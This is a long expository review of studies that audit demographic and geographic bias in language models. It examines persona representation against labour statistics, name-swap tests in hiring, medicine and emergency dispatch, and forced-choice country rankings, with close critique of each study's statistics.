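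Standard labels for effect sizes are a poor guide to what matters. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, and *The Dice Roll Method* gives the usual conventions of 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. For shares near 50%, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a "small" effect is a gap of 10 percentage points. Few people would call a gap that size between men's and women's chances of getting a loan small. For very rare groups, the ratio of the two shares matters as well as the gap.

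More than a billion people use AI systems, so a small gap can affect many of them. Suppose models give 10 million recommendations a year about job applicants from one group, and approve them 1 percentage point less often than equally good applicants from another. If employers follow the advice, 100,000 people lose an opportunity. Most applicants are unaffected, but the rest lose a great deal. Gaps also accumulate when the same people face several decisions. If one group passes each of five screening rounds 50% of the time and another passes 49% of the time, people in the second group are about 10% less likely to get through all five.

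An average can also understate the effect of a bias on borderline cases. In Temkit's study, earlier verdicts moved the probability of a "no" by about 5 points on average, but the standardised effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model was already uncertain. If a demographic bias follows the same pattern, it will mostly harm borderline applicants, and a test of clear-cut cases will underestimate it.

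A small effect can be unimportant even when a model has many users. If a model suggests salaries that are $5 a year lower for one group, the total across 100 million people is $500 million a year, but nobody is noticeably poorer. A shift in a score does no direct harm if it never changes a decision, or if nobody acts on the answer. Where a model replaces human judgement, a gap of 1 point may be smaller than the gap in the decisions people made before.

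## Comparing the people a model invents with official statistics

To find out which people a model tends to invent, researchers ask it for many stories, profiles or biographies without specifying who should appear in them. They label each person's gender, race or religion, calculate each group's share, and compare the shares with official figures. Seth and colleagues used this method to study caste in India, though most such audits concern the United States. The results depend heavily on how the researchers label people, how they word the request, and which official figures they choose.

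### Labelling invented people

The simplest way to learn a character's race is to prompt the model for it. *Generating the Modal Worker* describes an audit in which models filled in a form with fields for name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The form makes the labels clear, but it also requires the model to specify race, which most writing leaves out.

Other audits infer the labels from ordinary text. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *More of the Same*, counted the pronouns and titles in each biography and assigned it to the gender with the most. Race is harder, because stories rarely mention it. In the 500,000 stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, 90.9% of the responses identified characters by first name only. The researchers therefore divided each character among races according to

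share of race r for a name = people with that name and race / people with that name

The US census publishes surnames but not first names, so the study used Florida's voter records, which cover 27.4 million people with 447,170 different first names. If 70% of the voters with a certain name are White, 20% Black and 10% Hispanic, each character with that name adds 0.7 to the White total, 0.2 to the Black total and 0.1 to the Hispanic total.

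Each racial group's share of the voters was within 4.6 percentage points of its share in the census. But the records group Middle Eastern people with White people, and Pacific Islanders with Asians. The method can also hide a group's absence from the stories. If a model named every character Sarah, the method would count some of them as Black, in proportion to the Black share of Florida's Sarahs, even if every Sarah in the stories was plainly White.

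### An audit of 41 occupations

The June 2026 version of *Generating the Modal Worker* covers GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, all well behind the current leading models. The researchers asked each model for profiles of workers in 41 occupations "in the United States". They used the same prompt wording and default settings throughout, and started a new conversation for each profile. They then compared the results with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Developers have since retired some of the versions tested, so nobody can repeat the audit exactly.

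The paper reports more than 1.5 million profiles, but the method it describes would produce 1,271,000, with 10,000 per occupation from each of three models and 1,000 per occupation from DeepSeek. The discrepancy matters little, because with 10,000 profiles the margin of error for one occupation and model is at most 1 percentage point. The choice of occupations, models and wording creates more uncertainty.

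On average, the White share of the profiles was 31 points below the official share and the Black share was 9 points below. The Hispanic share was 17 points above and the Asian share 12 points above. These gaps add up to −11 rather than about zero. The official figures count many workers as both Hispanic and White, whereas the models gave more than one label in fewer than 1% of profiles. For example, a cook who is White and Hispanic counts towards both official shares, but would usually count only as Hispanic in the profiles. So about 11 points of the White shortfall probably come from labelling, which leaves about 20 to explain.

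The Black shortfall is smaller in percentage points but much larger in proportion, since Black workers make up only about 11% of the workforce in a typical occupation. The largest errors were in individual jobs. Roughly half of real housekeepers are Hispanic, but the Hispanic share was about 48 points too high across the models, and Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. Mistral's Asian share of biologists was 87 points too high, and DeepSeek's Asian share of librarians was 82 points too high.

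To see how varied the profiles were within each occupation, the researchers calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is each group's share. With two genders, H is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 if the split is even. The official figures average 0.66, which corresponds to a split of about 83/17. The models' averages ranged from 0.15 for Mistral, which corresponds to a 98/2 split, to 0.45 for Gemini. In more than half of the occupations, DeepSeek and Mistral gave essentially every worker the same gender. Gemini was also the most varied on race, with an average entropy close to the official one, although its housekeepers varied little.

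In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the model's profiles was the minority in the real workforce. In 20 of those 27, most of the profiles were of women. For example, women are 15% of real engineers but were 78% of the engineers Gemini invented. A model can therefore make an occupation look far less varied than it really is without reinforcing the usual stereotype about it.

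### Separating a uniform shift from exaggeration

As with Thaler and colleagues' measure of amplification, an average gap can hide exaggerated stereotypes because opposite errors cancel out. The audit separates this kind of exaggeration from a uniform shift with a logistic regression:

ln[m / (1 − m)] = α + β × (x − x₀)

For each occupation, m is a group's share of the profiles and x is its official share. The median official share across all occupations is x₀. When x equals x₀, the last term disappears, so the model's share in a typical occupation is 1 / (1 + e^(−α)), where α is the intercept. Subtracting x₀ from that share gives the uniform shift. The slope β measures how steeply the model's share rises with the official one.

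With all four models combined, α for women is −0.85, so the fitted share in a typical occupation is 30%. The official share there is about 36%, so the shift is −6 points. The slope is 13.26, whereas a perfectly accurate model would have a slope of about 5 if the occupations ranged evenly from all-male to all-female. A steep slope is evidence of exaggeration, but an S shape alone is not, because every curve of this form has one. The slopes for the separate models run from 6.81 for Gemini to 27.61 for DeepSeek, so all four seem to exaggerate the division between men's and women's jobs.

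Chefs show how far an occupation can depart from this curve. Women make up 23% of real chefs, so the combined regression gives

−0.85 + 13.26 × (0.23 − 0.36) = −2.57

This corresponds to 7% women, but women were between 59% and 100% of the chefs in every model's profiles. The researchers prefer a robust regression, which gives little weight to occupations far from the curve. Giving outliers little weight is sensible when they are faulty measurements, but all four models did produce mostly female chefs.

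Reducing the weight of outliers may explain why the results for women conflict. The paper reports that women are modestly over-represented on average, but the combined regression gives a shift of −6.1 points. The shifts for the separate models are +10.7 (GPT-4), +9.1 (DeepSeek), +6.9 (Mistral) and −7.6 (Gemini). In the ordinary regression, which doesn't reduce the weight of outliers, Gemini's shift is about +1, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −9 to +13. The direction of the uniform shift for women is therefore uncertain. Mickel and colleagues found more women than men across occupations in text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which makes an overall excess of women more plausible.

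The p-values don't settle the question either, because those for the intercept test whether a group's share in a typical occupation differs from 50%, when the relevant comparison is with the official share. The robust regression also has implausibly small standard errors. For women in GPT-4's profiles, the standard error is 0.006, compared with 0.226 in the ordinary regression. A difference that large suggests the robust regression treats thousands of profiles of the same occupation as independent evidence.

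The shortage of Black workers in the generated profiles is much better established. The combined regression puts their share of the profiles at 0.3% in a typical occupation, where 11% of real workers are Black, and at only 5% where 25% of real workers are Black. In the ordinary regressions, the 95% confidence intervals for a typical occupation stay below 4% for every model. The slope for Black workers is flatter than in reality because the models leave them out of almost every job, with a few exceptions such as GPT-4's security guards and bus drivers, so the flatter slope does not show a reduction in stereotyping.

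The average excess of 12 points for Asian workers comes partly from extreme cases such as the biologists. In the robust regressions, every model except Gemini produced slightly too few Asian workers in a typical occupation. Using the average to correct a model would risk making its output less accurate for most occupations.

### Why stories and profiles disagree about race

Stories from 2023 models show nearly the opposite racial pattern. Shieh and colleagues used 100 prompts set in classrooms, workplaces and personal relationships. When the prompts gave no character power over another, some minority groups appeared up to about a hundred times less often than their share of the US population implies. They appeared more often in subordinate roles. For example, many struggling students were called Maria.

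The two audits differ in their models, dates, labels and official figures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But both include a version of GPT-4, and their results still differ on whether White people appear too often or too rarely. A model's training corpus is the same whether someone asks for a story or a profile, so each group's share of the corpus can't alone explain such a reversal.

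The ethnicity field itself may be part of the explanation. American writers seldom describe a White engineer as White, and a model writing a story can likewise call her Sarah without mentioning her race. Filling in an ethnicity field requires an explicit label, and explicit labels in the corpus may refer disproportionately to minorities. Researchers could test this by asking one model for the same profiles with and without the field, then estimating race from the names in both sets.

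A shortage of White people in the training text is unlikely to explain why the models generate too few of them. Post-training is a more plausible cause, since it greatly changed the share of women in the OLMo models' outputs. *Generating the Modal Worker* argues that similar results from American, Chinese and French models point to shared sources such as web text. Shared sources may explain the link between housekeeping and Hispanic workers. But the results could also be similar because developers use similar post-training methods and sometimes train on the outputs of one another's models, or because all four models received the same prompt.

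In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) found other large departures from official figures. They use "deviation bias" for a gap between a group's share in a model's text and its share of the real population. "Stereotype bias" is a consistent association between a group and a trait, which researchers can detect without outside figures. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+ for people's politics, religion, sexual orientation, class and occupation.

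Because the prompts specified a group or hinted at one with a name such as Jose, the study measured which traits the models gave people, not which people they included. When the prompts gave only names, the models made at least 70.6% of the people in every group liberal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none of 50 people with Hispanic names heterosexual, and Command R+ made none of 500 men lower-class. But when the prompts specified baby boomers, Llama made all of them conservative and heterosexual.

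Writers usually leave out the label "heterosexual", as they do "White", so the form could cause this shortage too. That explanation works less well for the excess of liberals, since writers often state both liberal and conservative views. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the results to a lack of training text about, for example, older people who are gay or bisexual, but they did not count such text, so this is a guess.

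The choice of names also seems to matter. With names meant to suggest White people, between 72% and 82% of the profiles were Jewish, depending on the model. When the prompt specified a White person, 84% of Llama's profiles were Christian. With 50 profiles per racial group, the margin of error is at most 14 points, far too small to explain the difference. The names may have suggested a religion as well as a race.

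Correct shares would still leave the question of how a model describes people. Mickel and colleagues first found words that appeared unusually often with each gender. They then compared biographies whose gender the model had chosen with biographies whose gender the prompt had specified. Their measure of the distance between two sets of words, C and T, is

CH(C, T) = (1 / |C|) × Σ min d(c, t)

This measure matches each word c in the first set with the word t in the second set that is closest in meaning, then averages the distances d. The final score subtracts the distance to the words for specified men from the distance to the words for specified women. This score differed significantly between women and men when the choice of gender was left to the model. Some of the words were also familiar stereotypes, such as "compassionate" and "empathetic" for women. The models had therefore increased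 the number of women but still described them in gendered terms.

### Religion in everyday advice

An audit can also look for a missing topic rather than a missing group of people. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 150 questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness and honesty. An answer scored 1 if it mentioned any religion, religious leader or practice such as prayer or meditation, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.084, or about one mention in twelve answers. The score doesn't show which religions the models left out. That would require counting the religions they named and comparing the counts with a reference distribution, such as each religion's share of believers.

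There is no official statistic on how often advice should mention religion, so Wingate and colleagues surveyed 1,125 American adults. Each rated 10 questions from a pool of 343, on a scale from 1 (an answer would definitely not mention religion) to 5 (it definitely would). The average rating was around 3, or "maybe". The researchers then kept the 150 questions on which the models differed most from the survey, so the average of 0.084 is a poor measure of how often models mention religion in response to ordinary questions. Across all 343 questions, the models' scores correlated weakly with people's expectations (0.257).

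The survey asked what people would expect in a conversation between "two ordinary people". Someone might expect a neighbour to bring up God without wanting software to do so. One of the 150 questions is "How old is the universe?", and GPT-5.4's answer of about 13.8 billion years counts as an omission because it leaves out religious accounts of creation. The survey doesn't provide a strong enough argument for calling this a bias. There is a better case for calling an omission a bias when the question is about recovering from past mistakes, because confession or a conversation with a priest might be useful advice to a religious user.

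The paper's results section reports that models mention religion more in answers about grief than in answers about ethics and meaning, but its discussion section has the reverse. Religious text is abundant online, so a lack of it is unlikely to explain the omissions. Wingate and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidelines for their models barely mention religion, and suggest that nobody planned the pattern. They didn't compare base models with post-trained ones, which would directly test whether post-training is responsible.

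### Reality, equal shares or context

Whether a group counts as over- or under-represented in the persona audit also depends on the reference distribution. The table shows the ratio of each group's share of profiles in a typical occupation to its official share and to an equal share of 25%. The profile shares are estimates from the audit's combined regression.

| Group | Official share | Share of profiles | Ratio to official share | Ratio to equal share |
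|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 79% | 47% | 0.59 | 1.86 |
| Hispanic | 18% | 28% | 1.51 | 1.11 |
| Black | 11% | 0.3% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Asian | 4% | 8% | 1.77 | 0.31 |

The shares don't add up to 100% because the typical occupation is different for each group. White workers are under-represented compared with official statistics but over-represented compared with equal representation. Asian workers are over-represented compared with official statistics and under-represented compared with equal representation, although their figures are sensitive to the type of regression. Black workers are almost absent, so they are under-represented by both standards.

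Official figures are a natural standard when people use a model to represent a real population. Designers, for instance, use invented profiles to imagine their customers. If they ask for 100 American nurses and the model makes them all women, the designers may overlook what male nurses need. Official figures also let anyone check the result.

The main objection to matching official statistics is that they partly reflect past discrimination, and a model that copies them can make its effects look natural. For example, in the 25 occupations with enough official pay data, men typically earned $7,592 more than women. The median gap was zero in three of the four models' profiles and $750 in Gemini's. An economist simulating the labour market would want the real gap, but few people would want a model to add it to a story about two colleagues. It is also unclear which population a model should match,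 because the share of women differs between engineers working today, those graduating this year and those working worldwide.

Equal shares avoid the need for official data and make smaller groups more visible. *Generating the Modal Worker* cites research in which role models who defy stereotypes increased people's motivation and confidence. But each group's share depends on how many categories are used. With four racial categories, each would get 25%. With the seven that Shieh and colleagues used, each would get about 14%, and Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders would be as common as White people. Splitting Asians into several nationalities would raise the total Asian share even if the population stayed the same. Equal shares make more sense for two groups of similar size, such as men and women.

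A third option is to set each group's share according to the request. Any rule with fixed shares would risk repeating the error Google's Gemini image generator made in 2024, when it produced pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers. But a request for "an American engineer" gives little context, and even "a typical housekeeper" is ambiguous. A Hispanic woman is a reasonable answer to one such request, but 10,000 profiles of Hispanic women would misrepresent the occupation. A model that writes each profile in a separate conversation has no information about whether it will be one of many. The persona audit suggests testing whether asking for "a random" engineer instead of "a typical" one produces more variety.

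Context seems the right starting point because it determines which population the request is about. If the request is about a real population, official figures are the best default, since a user who wants something else can say so. In open-ended fiction, no exact share for each group seems right. An audit can still look for results that are hard to defend by any standard, such as the near-absence of a group that makes up 11% of the people in question.

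### The assumptions behind a claim of erasure

A ratio can show that a group is nearly absent, but it can't show that this absence is harmful. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, a paper on language technology, list six things that researchers need to specify before they can establish erasure. For Black workers in the persona audit, they might be:

| Component | Example |
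|---|---|
| Target: who or what is missing | Black workers |
| Object of analysis: where they are missing | The ethnicity fields of the profiles |
| Base knowledge: what the output should reflect | The US workforce in 2023 |
| Background conditions: the harmful pattern that the output may reproduce | The exclusion of Black people from many occupations |
| Alternative: a better output | Profiles that match the official shares |
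| De-emphasis: how the output differs from the alternative | A Black share of 0.3% instead of 11% |

If the official shares reflect past exclusion, profiles that match them will reproduce some of it. Liu and colleagues' definition requires only that the alternative profiles reproduce less of the harmful pattern than the model's actual output does. Official shares and equal shares both meet that requirement, so the definition does not determine which standard to use.

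White workers have the largest shortfall in percentage points, but under this definition a shortfall counts as erasure only if it reproduces a harmful pattern. Two researchers who accept every number in the audit could still disagree about whether such a pattern exists.

Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that they rarely stated what a better output would be. One was Schwöbel and colleagues' study of missing countries, which compared the probability of each country's name with its share of English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why the probabilities should match that share rather than, for example, reflect where the model's users live. They also question whether the study measures the erasure of countries or of the English speakers in them.

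Liu and colleagues warn that erasure can appear in a single output, not only across many. Their main example is a news summary that says a man died in an "officer-involved shooting", which hides the fact that the police shot him. In another example, Claude and ChatGPT each listed three female researchers in deep learning and included Yoshua Bengio, a man, in a place that should have gone to a woman.

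## Swapping names and forcing choices to see how groups are treated

A model can mention a group in proportion to its share of the population and still rate its members as less credible or worth a lower salary. Researchers mainly use two designs to test for such unequal treatment. In a counterfactual swap, they change only a name or group label in a prompt and measure how the output changes. In a forced choice, they name two groups or places and make the model pick one.

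### Swapping countries, politicians and companies

Elbouanani and colleagues inserted the names of 228 countries and territories, 984 politicians and 1,200 companies into thousands of sentences, and had 16 open models classify each sentence. The models performed four tasks for each type of name. For countries, they judged the credibility of an action, the urgency of a humanitarian crisis, the seriousness of a legal violation and the sentiment of the sentence. The experiment used three languages (English, Russian and Chinese) and four versions of the prompt, and produced 1.9 billion data points, which the researchers averaged by name before testing.

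GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences, following instructions to make the correct label clear from the wording, whatever the country. In one, a country publishes an ambitious plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners ask for verification. The correct label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria, so any difference in how a model labels the two versions must come from the name.

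To calculate the bias score, the researchers give each label a weight, with higher weights for more favourable labels. "Credible" has a weight of 2 and "not credible" a weight of 1. The raw score for name i in sentence j is

s(i, j) = Σ (weight of label × model's probability of that label)

They then compare this with the scores of all the other names in the same sentence:

δ(i, j) = (s(i, j) − mean score of all names) / standard deviation of all names' scores

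The average of δ over all the sentences in a task is the name's bias score for that task, and the average over the four tasks is its overall score. Here is an example with three invented countries and two sentences:

| | "Credible", sentence 1 | Raw score | δ | "Credible", sentence 2 | Raw score | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8% | 1.08 | +1.22 | 70% | 1.70 | +1.22 |
| Country B | 5% | 1.05 | 0 | 50% | 1.50 | 0 |
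| Country C | 2% | 1.02 | −1.22 | 30% | 1.30 | −1.22 |

In sentence 1, the model confidently gives all three countries the same label. In sentence 2, it gives A and C opposite labels. The values of δ are the same for both sentences because the formula divides by the spread. If A ranked first in one sentence and last in the other, its average would be zero. So the bias score mostly measures how consistently a name ranks above the others, and a high score doesn't mean the name often changes the label.

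The main differences between groups were:

| Comparison | Average scores | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Western and Global South countries | 0.277 and −0.053 | 1.94 |
| Female and male politicians | 0.075 and −0.019 | 0.99 |
| Centre or left-wing and right-wing politicians | 0.040 and −0.052 | 0.96 |
| Western and Global South companies | 0.045 and −0.023 | 0.60 |

By the usual conventions, the first three effects are large and the last is medium. Sweden had the highest score of any country (+0.62) and North Korea the lowest (−1.26). The richest fifth of countries scored above average on every task and the poorest fifth below. But some countries scored well on some tasks and badly on others. Israel, for example, averaged +0.149 on three tasks and −0.427 on the one about violations of international law.

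Larger models had stronger biases, with an average absolute score of 0.105 compared with 0.076 for smaller models (d = 0.29, a small effect). Given how the score works, larger models could score higher because they rank countries more consistently, even if each swap changes their probabilities no more than in smaller models.

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, appeared to reduce average bias from 0.432 in base models to 0.346, but the effect size of 0.086 is negligible. The paper reports the same two averages for a separate finding about differences between languages, with an effect size of 0.434, so at least one of the results probably contains an error. The biases had the same direction in base and instruction-tuned models, which suggests that they originate in pretraining.

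The swap hardly affected accuracy for most names, but North Korea's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.10 below the average for countries, and 0.16 below on the credibility task. Even with the best prompt, the average F1 score was only 0.78 for countries and 0.65 for companies. Perhaps the models were weak, or perhaps the sentences didn't always make the correct label clear, especially on a task with six grades of regulatory violation. If a sentence leaves the grade unclear, it is less clear that a model should ignore what it learned about the company in training.

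The researchers checked whether synthetic sentences give the same results as real ones. They took real sentences from news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked claims, replaced the names with a placeholder, and had GPT-5.1 rewrite sentences that contained other clues, such as gender. They then generated synthetic sentences for the same tasks and calculated every name's score on both sets. For the base version of Llama 3 70B in English, the correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.88 to 0.95. Across seven models and three languages, they ranged from 0.57 to 0.98. This is good evidence that synthetic sentences are an adequate substitute in this kind of test. It doesn't show that a model would favour the same countries when writing a news summary, because the models were only asked to label the sentences in both sets.

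All 16 models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models don't favour the West on everything. *PowerBench* tested 24 recent models on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the target. Refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the American and Chinese sides. When users wanted someone else to lose power, the odds of a refusal were 17% lower if the target was on the American side, so models protected American targets slightly less. When users wanted to gain power at nobody's expense, models slightly favoured Americans. American and Chinese models showed the same pattern.

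### Making a model choose between two places

Kerche, Zook and Graham, in *The silicon gaze* (2026), put 20.3 million forced choices to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They instructed the model to pick one place and reply with only its name. Their 311 questions ranged from which country is safer to where people are more beautiful. They asked about countries, states, cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

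With 197 countries, each question requires 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries, since "Germany or Brazil" and "Brazil or Germany" are asked separately. The researchers used both orders because, in early tests, the model answered some questions by always choosing the first country listed. A country gains a point if the model picks it in both orders and loses a point if the model picks it in neither. If the answers conflict, neither country's score changes. Scores can therefore range from −196 to 196.

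About 16% of comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. Ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions, such as which country's people are more stupid, and least common for questions about safety or political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that post-training taught the model to avoid judging people's personal traits.

When the question was where people are smarter, every high-income country was in the top group, most African countries were in the lowest, and Chad came last. In all three cities, the neighbourhoods that ranked highest for beautiful people tended to be whiter or richer. Wealth doesn't explain every ranking, since Iran came first for poetry and Nigeria ranked high for music.

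The model gave the same answer to a repeated query 97% of the time, but a mild preference could produce that consistency. The researchers used a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60/40 preference into roughly 98/2, so two runs would agree about 97% of the time. The scoring rule also gives a slight preference the same point as an overwhelming one. A map of the results can therefore look far more polarised than the model's underlying probabilities.

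The choices were also not always transitive. The model could choose A over B and B over C, but C over A. So the rankings summarise many separate comparisons and may not reflect a single scale of "smartness" inside the model.

Kerche and colleagues explain the rankings with five types of bias:

| Type | Proposed mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The model has little accessible text about a place | African countries rank low for bread |
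| Pattern | Certain words often appear near a place's name | Rich countries rank high for smart people |
| Averaging | The model reduces many sources to one popular story | Iran ranks first for poetry |
| Trope | The model repeats a familiar stereotype | North Korea ranks as the stingiest country |
| Proxy | The model relies on something measurable in place of a vague quality | Countries with many start-ups rank high for entrepreneurial spirit |

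These hypotheses are reasonable, but the study doesn't test them. The researchers describe their discussion as interpretive and did not correlate the rankings with other measures. The types overlap, and together they can explain almost any result. For example, a lack of text supposedly lowers African countries' rankings for bread but raises Iran's for poetry and Nigeria's for musicians, because a few famous names dominate the little text available.

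The University of Oxford headline *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* also goes further than the evidence. Outsiders cannot check whether ChatGPT amplifies inequalities in its training corpus, because OpenAI has not published that corpus.

A more basic objection is that few people ask ChatGPT for one-word verdicts on whole nations. Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a choice suppresses nuance and may hide the effects of attempts to reduce bias. When they asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world without forcing a choice, it discussed several criteria and listed several countries. All of them were rich and most were Western, so some of the preference seems to persist in ordinary use, although this was a single conversation. The test is more relevant to software that asks a model for one-word answers, such as an app that ranks travel destinations.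 For other uses, it shows what the model would choose if forced to, but not how often a user would see that choice.

### Hiring decisions

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to compare job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients, and let them decline to choose. When four applications differed only in a name that signalled race, the models ranked them equal every time. The models also ranked applications equal when they differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not specific to race. If the test had forbidden ties, the models would have had to rank the applications arbitrarily, and the order in which the applications were listed would probably have influenced the ranking.

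Models can also recognise this kind of test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. To disguise the test, the researchers also varied the quality of the applications while keeping it balanced across races, and the figure fell to 2%.

Across ratings, yes-or-no decisions and disguised rankings, none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.092. Being listed first improved a profile's rank by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any demographic effect in the rankings. The evidence against a ranking penalty is strong for hiring and weaker for lending and triage, where the test could have missed a small one. Each area also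 had only 12 basic profiles.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed the design of field experiments in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real American job postings and asked whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across the 24,024 pairs. A field experiment with 108 large employers found a gap of 1.6 points.

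Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and four had no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, though GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the older bias and then became more precise. That may be right, but only one model in this comparison shows the older bias, and the corpora also changed between models.

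*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested how five mostly older models estimate salaries from résumés. Each of the 2,484 résumés had 12 versions with the same work history, education and skills. The male versions got estimates between 0.98% and 2.82% higher on average, depending on the model and on whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. On a salary of $60,000, that is about $590 to $1,690 a year.

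Besides changing the gender, the researchers had added stereotyped descriptions to the versions, so a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". An employer might well pay those roles differently. In a follow-up on 300 résumés, they gave both versions the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played the senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions explained the rest.

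Both of these hiring studies tested DeepSeek models. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 called women back more often than men, by 2.12 points, whereas the DeepSeek model that Keita and colleagues tested gave men higher salaries. The versions and prompts may differ, but the same model could favour women for interviews and still give them lower salaries. An employer who tests only one of these decisions could easily miss a bias in the other.

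### Patients and emergency calls

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found little sign of unequal treatment in medicine. They gave 17 models cases of patients in pain and varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Any differences in the models' ratings of pain severity were smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

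The result for opioids is weaker. In the first part of the study, which tested four models, the data could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model clearly made a large difference. The same White male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

Other medical audits have reported larger effects. In an earlier study of emergency triage by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Some of those decisions might have changed without the swap. Young and Matthews cite a test in which rerunning an identical prompt changed 8.7% of a clinical system's actions. The two tests used different systems, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but a rate of 9.9% would be weak evidence of a gender effect in a model whose decisions change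 almost that often when a prompt is rerun. Even with a high rate, women and men could be treated equally on average, if as many changes favour women as men.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, show why the choice of cases matters. They had 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, assign one of five priority levels to invented emergency calls in English and Chinese. They then changed one detail in a call, such as whether a man who left a bag at a subway station wore Islamic dress.

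The average change was 0.015 of a level when the call made the priority obvious, as with a stabbing in progress, and 0.207 when it didn't, as with someone loitering. All 34 changes of half a level or more came from ambiguous calls. These averages ignore the direction of each change, so random variation inflates them, probably more for ambiguous calls. But several scenarios had a significant shift in one direction, which is hard to attribute to chance.

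These shifts didn't follow a simple stereotype. In English, signs that the man was Muslim raised the priority of the abandoned-bag call by an average of 0.385 levels, but lowered the priority of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233. Claude lowered the monument call's priority by 1.667 levels. When a caller reported that a man was following them home, describing him as Black lowered the priority by 0.220. Perhaps post-training has led some models to treat callers as less credible when they mention a person's religion or race. That could protect an innocent bystander but also delay help for someone in danger.

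Real cases that need human judgement are often ambiguous, so a test made up of obvious cases could make a model look fairer than it would be in use.

### Names in real conversations

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used real ChatGPT conversations, which few researchers outside OpenAI can access. They replayed the opening messages to six OpenAI models with the user's name changed, since ChatGPT can store a user's name between conversations. In the hiring and medical audits, the name belonged to the person being judged, but here it belongs to the person asking for help.

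One message was a request for 5 simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering answers depended on the name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the mix no longer differed between names.

Another language model classified whether the difference between paired answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. Because answers also vary at random, the researchers subtracted the rate of differences that went against the stereotype from the rate that reinforced it. For example, if 60 of 10,000 pairs reinforced a stereotype and 52 went against it, the net rate would be 0.08%.

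For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% across a random set of English prompts. It was highest for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5-turbo's rate exceeded 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The biases were 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before. Answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race.

This is the most realistic of these tests, and the effects it found are among the smallest. But it has important limits. OpenAI was studying its own models, and nobody else can rerun the analysis on the same private chats. The model that judged the answers agreed well with human raters about gender but less well about race. Changing only the stored name also misses any bias triggered by what people ask about or how they write, such as their use of a regional dialect.

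### What a swap doesn't hold constant

Writers seldom mention that someone is White or male, so the same sentence is often more natural for some groups than for others. Swapping names relies on the assumption that the sentence is equally natural for all of them. Linguists use the term markedness for the difference between groups that writers label and default groups that they don't.

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, argue that markedness can distort the results of swaps. They had older open models, such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, judge whether sentences that named a racial group were positive, neutral or negative. For each group they calculated

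gap = group's false positive rate − average false positive rate of all groups

where a false positive for "negative" is a positive or neutral sentence that the model labels negative. With many of the models, the rate for White people was above average, and neutral job descriptions seemed less positive to the models when they described, say, a "White cartoonist".

Kohankhaki and colleagues think the rarity of the phrase "White cartoonist" in the training text is a more likely explanation for these models' results than prejudice against White people. They found similar oddities for other default groups, by gender and sexuality, which supports their explanation. But a proper test would require training a model on text that labels every group equally often, and they have not done this. They suggest also testing the sentence with no label, although "a cartoonist" could be of any race and so isn't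 a perfect substitute for "a White cartoonist".

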